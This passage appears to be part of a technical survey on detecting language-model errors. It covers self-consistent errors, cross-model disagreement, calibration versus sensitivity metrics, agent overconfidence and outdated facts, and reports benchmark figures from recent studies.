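A model that can decline to answer still has to pick the right questions to decline. Questions about facts it has never seen should be easier to identify, because its answers to them tend to vary. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors, where the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

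The table gives the range of AUROCs for separating each kind of error from correct answers, across four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

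The result for Semantic Entropy is almost true by definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have no entropy. More surprisingly, the probe scored 0.75 or above, so the activations contain some information about these errors. Part of that information may be about which kinds of question the model gets wrong, because probes trained on the other question set scored only 0.69 to 0.79. That would fit Yax and colleagues' finding that confidence follows output consistency on topics far from the training questions.

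Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer an explanation for why some errors are hard to detect. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may say he was born there, using the same process it uses to recall true facts about him. To find such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the model and measured how much the predicted answer changed. If blocking changed a wrong answer more than it changed correct answers on average, they called the error "associated".

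A probe of Llama 3 8B's activations separated ordinary errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.69 for associated errors. Token probability scored 0.86 on ordinary errors and 0.49 on associated ones. Some of this difference arises because associated errors were selected for resembling correct recall inside the model. But they are common enough to matter, making up about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects and 1% on the least popular. A user is therefore most likely to meet them on subjects where the model seems most reliable.

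Training the model to refuse didn't solve the problem. After training on questions that led to ordinary errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. After training on questions that led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Repeated errors can also be common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figure reached 28% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. These models are old, but the result is a reason not to accept an answer just because a model repeats it.

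*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found an internal signal that predicts which errors a model can correct, even when its outward behaviour does not. When a model can correct an error, it presumably had the right answer available but failed to produce it. If it learned only the false answer, it needs outside evidence to correct the error.

### What a second model can add

A second model may not have learned the same falsehood. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the first one's answer and measure how surprising each token is:

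$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $p_v$ is the second model's probability for each of the answer's $T$ tokens. If it gives every token a probability of 50%, the score is 2, and if it gives every token 1%, the score is 100. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

On a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the second model's surprise predicted the first model's errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. When a Qwen model of the same size checked OLMo 7B, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90. But on trivia, Qwen's own entropy predicted its errors better (0.82) than Llama's surprise did (0.75).

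*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares sampled answers from several models. If a model's answers agree with each other more than with the other models' answers, the method adds the difference to that model's uncertainty. On short factual questions, this raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method works best when a question has one right answer, because different correct answers also count as disagreement.

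How much a second model helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake, and the evidence on this seems to conflict. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time, according to Tan and colleagues. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Question format probably explains much of the difference. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and one is often more tempting than the rest, while an open question allows many. The 9.6% also counts only errors that the second model repeated in every sample.

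On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers couldn't have scored higher than that. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studies this ceiling in 67 models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the models were almost never all wrong when they had options to choose from, but sometimes were when they had to write their own answers to the same questions.

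Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. This rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26. Halving both models' error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 brings it down to 4.2%, so a more accurate checker helps more than a somewhat more independent one.

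In tests of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. When the researchers used the models' written judgments, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

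A consistency check can detect some shared errors without an answer key. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts only the false claim is consistent, so the check misses the firmly held errors that matter most here. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate.

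Retrieved documents can provide facts that no model has learned. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against such documents, but they didn't test this. The main weakness is that the documents may be wrong, and the small models in Setiawan's study often repeated a falsehood planted in a retrieved document.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

A confidence method can be well calibrated without taking the answer into account. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a method whose confidence is based only on how hard each question is. It gives every answer to a question the same confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, which would look excellent in most of the studies described so far.

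They therefore propose three further tests. Robustness measures whether confidence stays the same when the wording of the instructions changes but the answer doesn't. Stability measures whether it stays the same when the model phrases the same answer differently. Both are 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidences. Sensitivity measures whether confidence changes when the answer's meaning does. For each of $N$ questions, the researchers sample ten answers, group them by meaning, and compute

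$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\Delta_i(\text{common},\text{rare}) - \Delta_i(\text{common},\text{common})\bigr|$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the average difference in confidence between answers from two groups, here the most common and the rarest. If a method always gives "Paris" 80% and "Lyon" 30%, its sensitivity on that question is 0.5.

They tested ten methods on 11 models. The table shows some of the averages for science questions (SciQ) and for a question set with many obscure subjects (PopQA). SAPLMA is a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the answer.

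| Method | SciQ: ECE / sensitivity | PopQA: ECE / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.00 |
| Score from attention patterns | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.61 / 0.07 |
| Token probability | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.39 / 0.20 |
| Token probability with Platt scaling | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.33 / 0.25 |
| SAPLMA | 0.15 / 0.21 | 0.14 / 0.10 |

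On these two sets, all ten methods scored at least 0.89 for robustness and 0.92 for stability, so rewording caused few problems. However, the rewording changed only phrases such as "answer the question", not the question itself. The two methods with the lowest ECEs gave almost the same confidence when the answer was different. This is by design for P(IK), which estimates the chance of success before there is an answer, so it can help decide whether to answer but not which of two candidates to choose. Platt scaling reduced sensitivity sharply on both sets, probably because it narrowed the range of confidences.

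A good method can have low sensitivity. If the common answer and the rare one are both wrong, as must often happen with obscure subjects, it should give both low confidence. Sensitivity also doesn't depend on which answer gets more confidence, so a method that gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones could score well. In the simulation, a method that picked 0% or 100% at random scored 0.18, about the same as P(True) on SciQ. Sensitivity is therefore best used to find methods whose confidence doesn't depend on the answer, alongside a measure such as AUROC that accounts for correctness.

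### Agents that overestimate their chances

An agent often needs a confidence estimate before it has any answer, for example to decide whether to hand a task to a stronger model. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tested such estimates on tasks that require an agent to run commands on a computer, such as configuring a server or repairing code. Three open-weight models read each task's description, estimated their chance of success, and then attempted the task 32 times. The predicted rates below are the actual success rates plus the study's reported overconfidence.

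| Model | TBLite: predicted / actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% / 73% | 77% / 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% / 55% | 56% / 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 42% | 63% / 22% |

Every model was overconfident on both benchmarks. Their predictions were lower on the harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but their success rates fell further, so overconfidence grew from 13, 22 and 38 points to 15, 24 and 41. With about 100 tasks in each benchmark, increases of two or three points could be chance. Such small increases also suggest that a correction fitted on the easier tasks would have removed most of the average error on the harder ones. SuffiCE's confidence transferred much less well between two medical datasets, so developers shouldn't assume that a correction will work on new tasks.

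The average wasn't the only problem. On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On TBLite, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and 0.30 to 0.40 for the two small models. If each model had stated its own average success rate for every task, the scores would have been better, no worse than 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 for the others.

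Judging the work afterwards helped somewhat. Qwen and GLM-5.2 each picked one of Qwen's 32 attempts at each TBLite task. Qwen's picks succeeded 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect one. The stronger second model was again the better judge, but it still missed about half of the possible improvement over a random choice.

### Missing facts and outdated ones

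A task description rarely lists everything about the computer that could cause a failure, and an agent may find out only by trying. Ordinary questions can also leave out important facts. Suppose 1,000 dog owners ask about prednisone and all give their dog's weight, but 50 of the dogs already take a drug that makes prednisone dangerous, and none of the owners mention it. If the model's answer is otherwise right, its calibrated confidence is 95% for every owner, so even with perfect calibration it makes 50 confident errors. Recalibration can't fix this because nothing in the prompts separates those 50 owners from the rest.

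A vet avoids this by asking every owner about other medicines, even when nothing seems to be missing, but a model that asks only when its confidence is low wouldn't avoid it. Models also seem to be poor at anticipating how information they haven't seen would affect their answers. In Javadov and colleagues' experiment, they rarely expected a missing input to change their answers, though it often did. Those models were at least told which input was missing, whereas the dog owners' prompts don't indicate this.

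Facts that change after training cause a similar problem. Kalai and Vempala exclude it by assuming an unchanging world, and they list outdated training data as a separate cause of hallucination. Suppose a model names the holders of 1,000 public offices with 95% accuracy and 95% confidence, and a fifth of the offices then change hands. Its accuracy drops to 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%, but its confidence stays at 95%. The old names are familiar, the model repeats them consistently, and other models trained on text from the same period will agree. Recalibrating on recent questions could lower the average confidence to 76%, but as with the African languages, it wouldn't show which answers had become wrong.

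A model that knows the date could do a little better by adjusting its confidence to the kind of fact. Birthplaces don't change, so it could keep its 95% for those. For offices where a fifth get a new holder each year, its confidence should fall to 76% after one year and 61% after two. Most of the calibration results described so far come from question sets with fixed answers, so they don't show whether models make this adjustment. Testing for it is also hard because automated judgments of correctness can be unreliable for time-sensitive questions, as Xia and colleagues note.

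Retrieval can supply the new officeholder's name, but it conflicts with one of the defences against false documents. Setiawan's most cautious check has the model abstain when a passage contradicts its answer from memory. An up-to-date passage about a changed fact also contradicts that answer, so the model would abstain even though the passage is correct. Telling a correction from a falsehood requires the passage's date and information about the source's reliability, which the model's confidence in its old answer doesn't provide.
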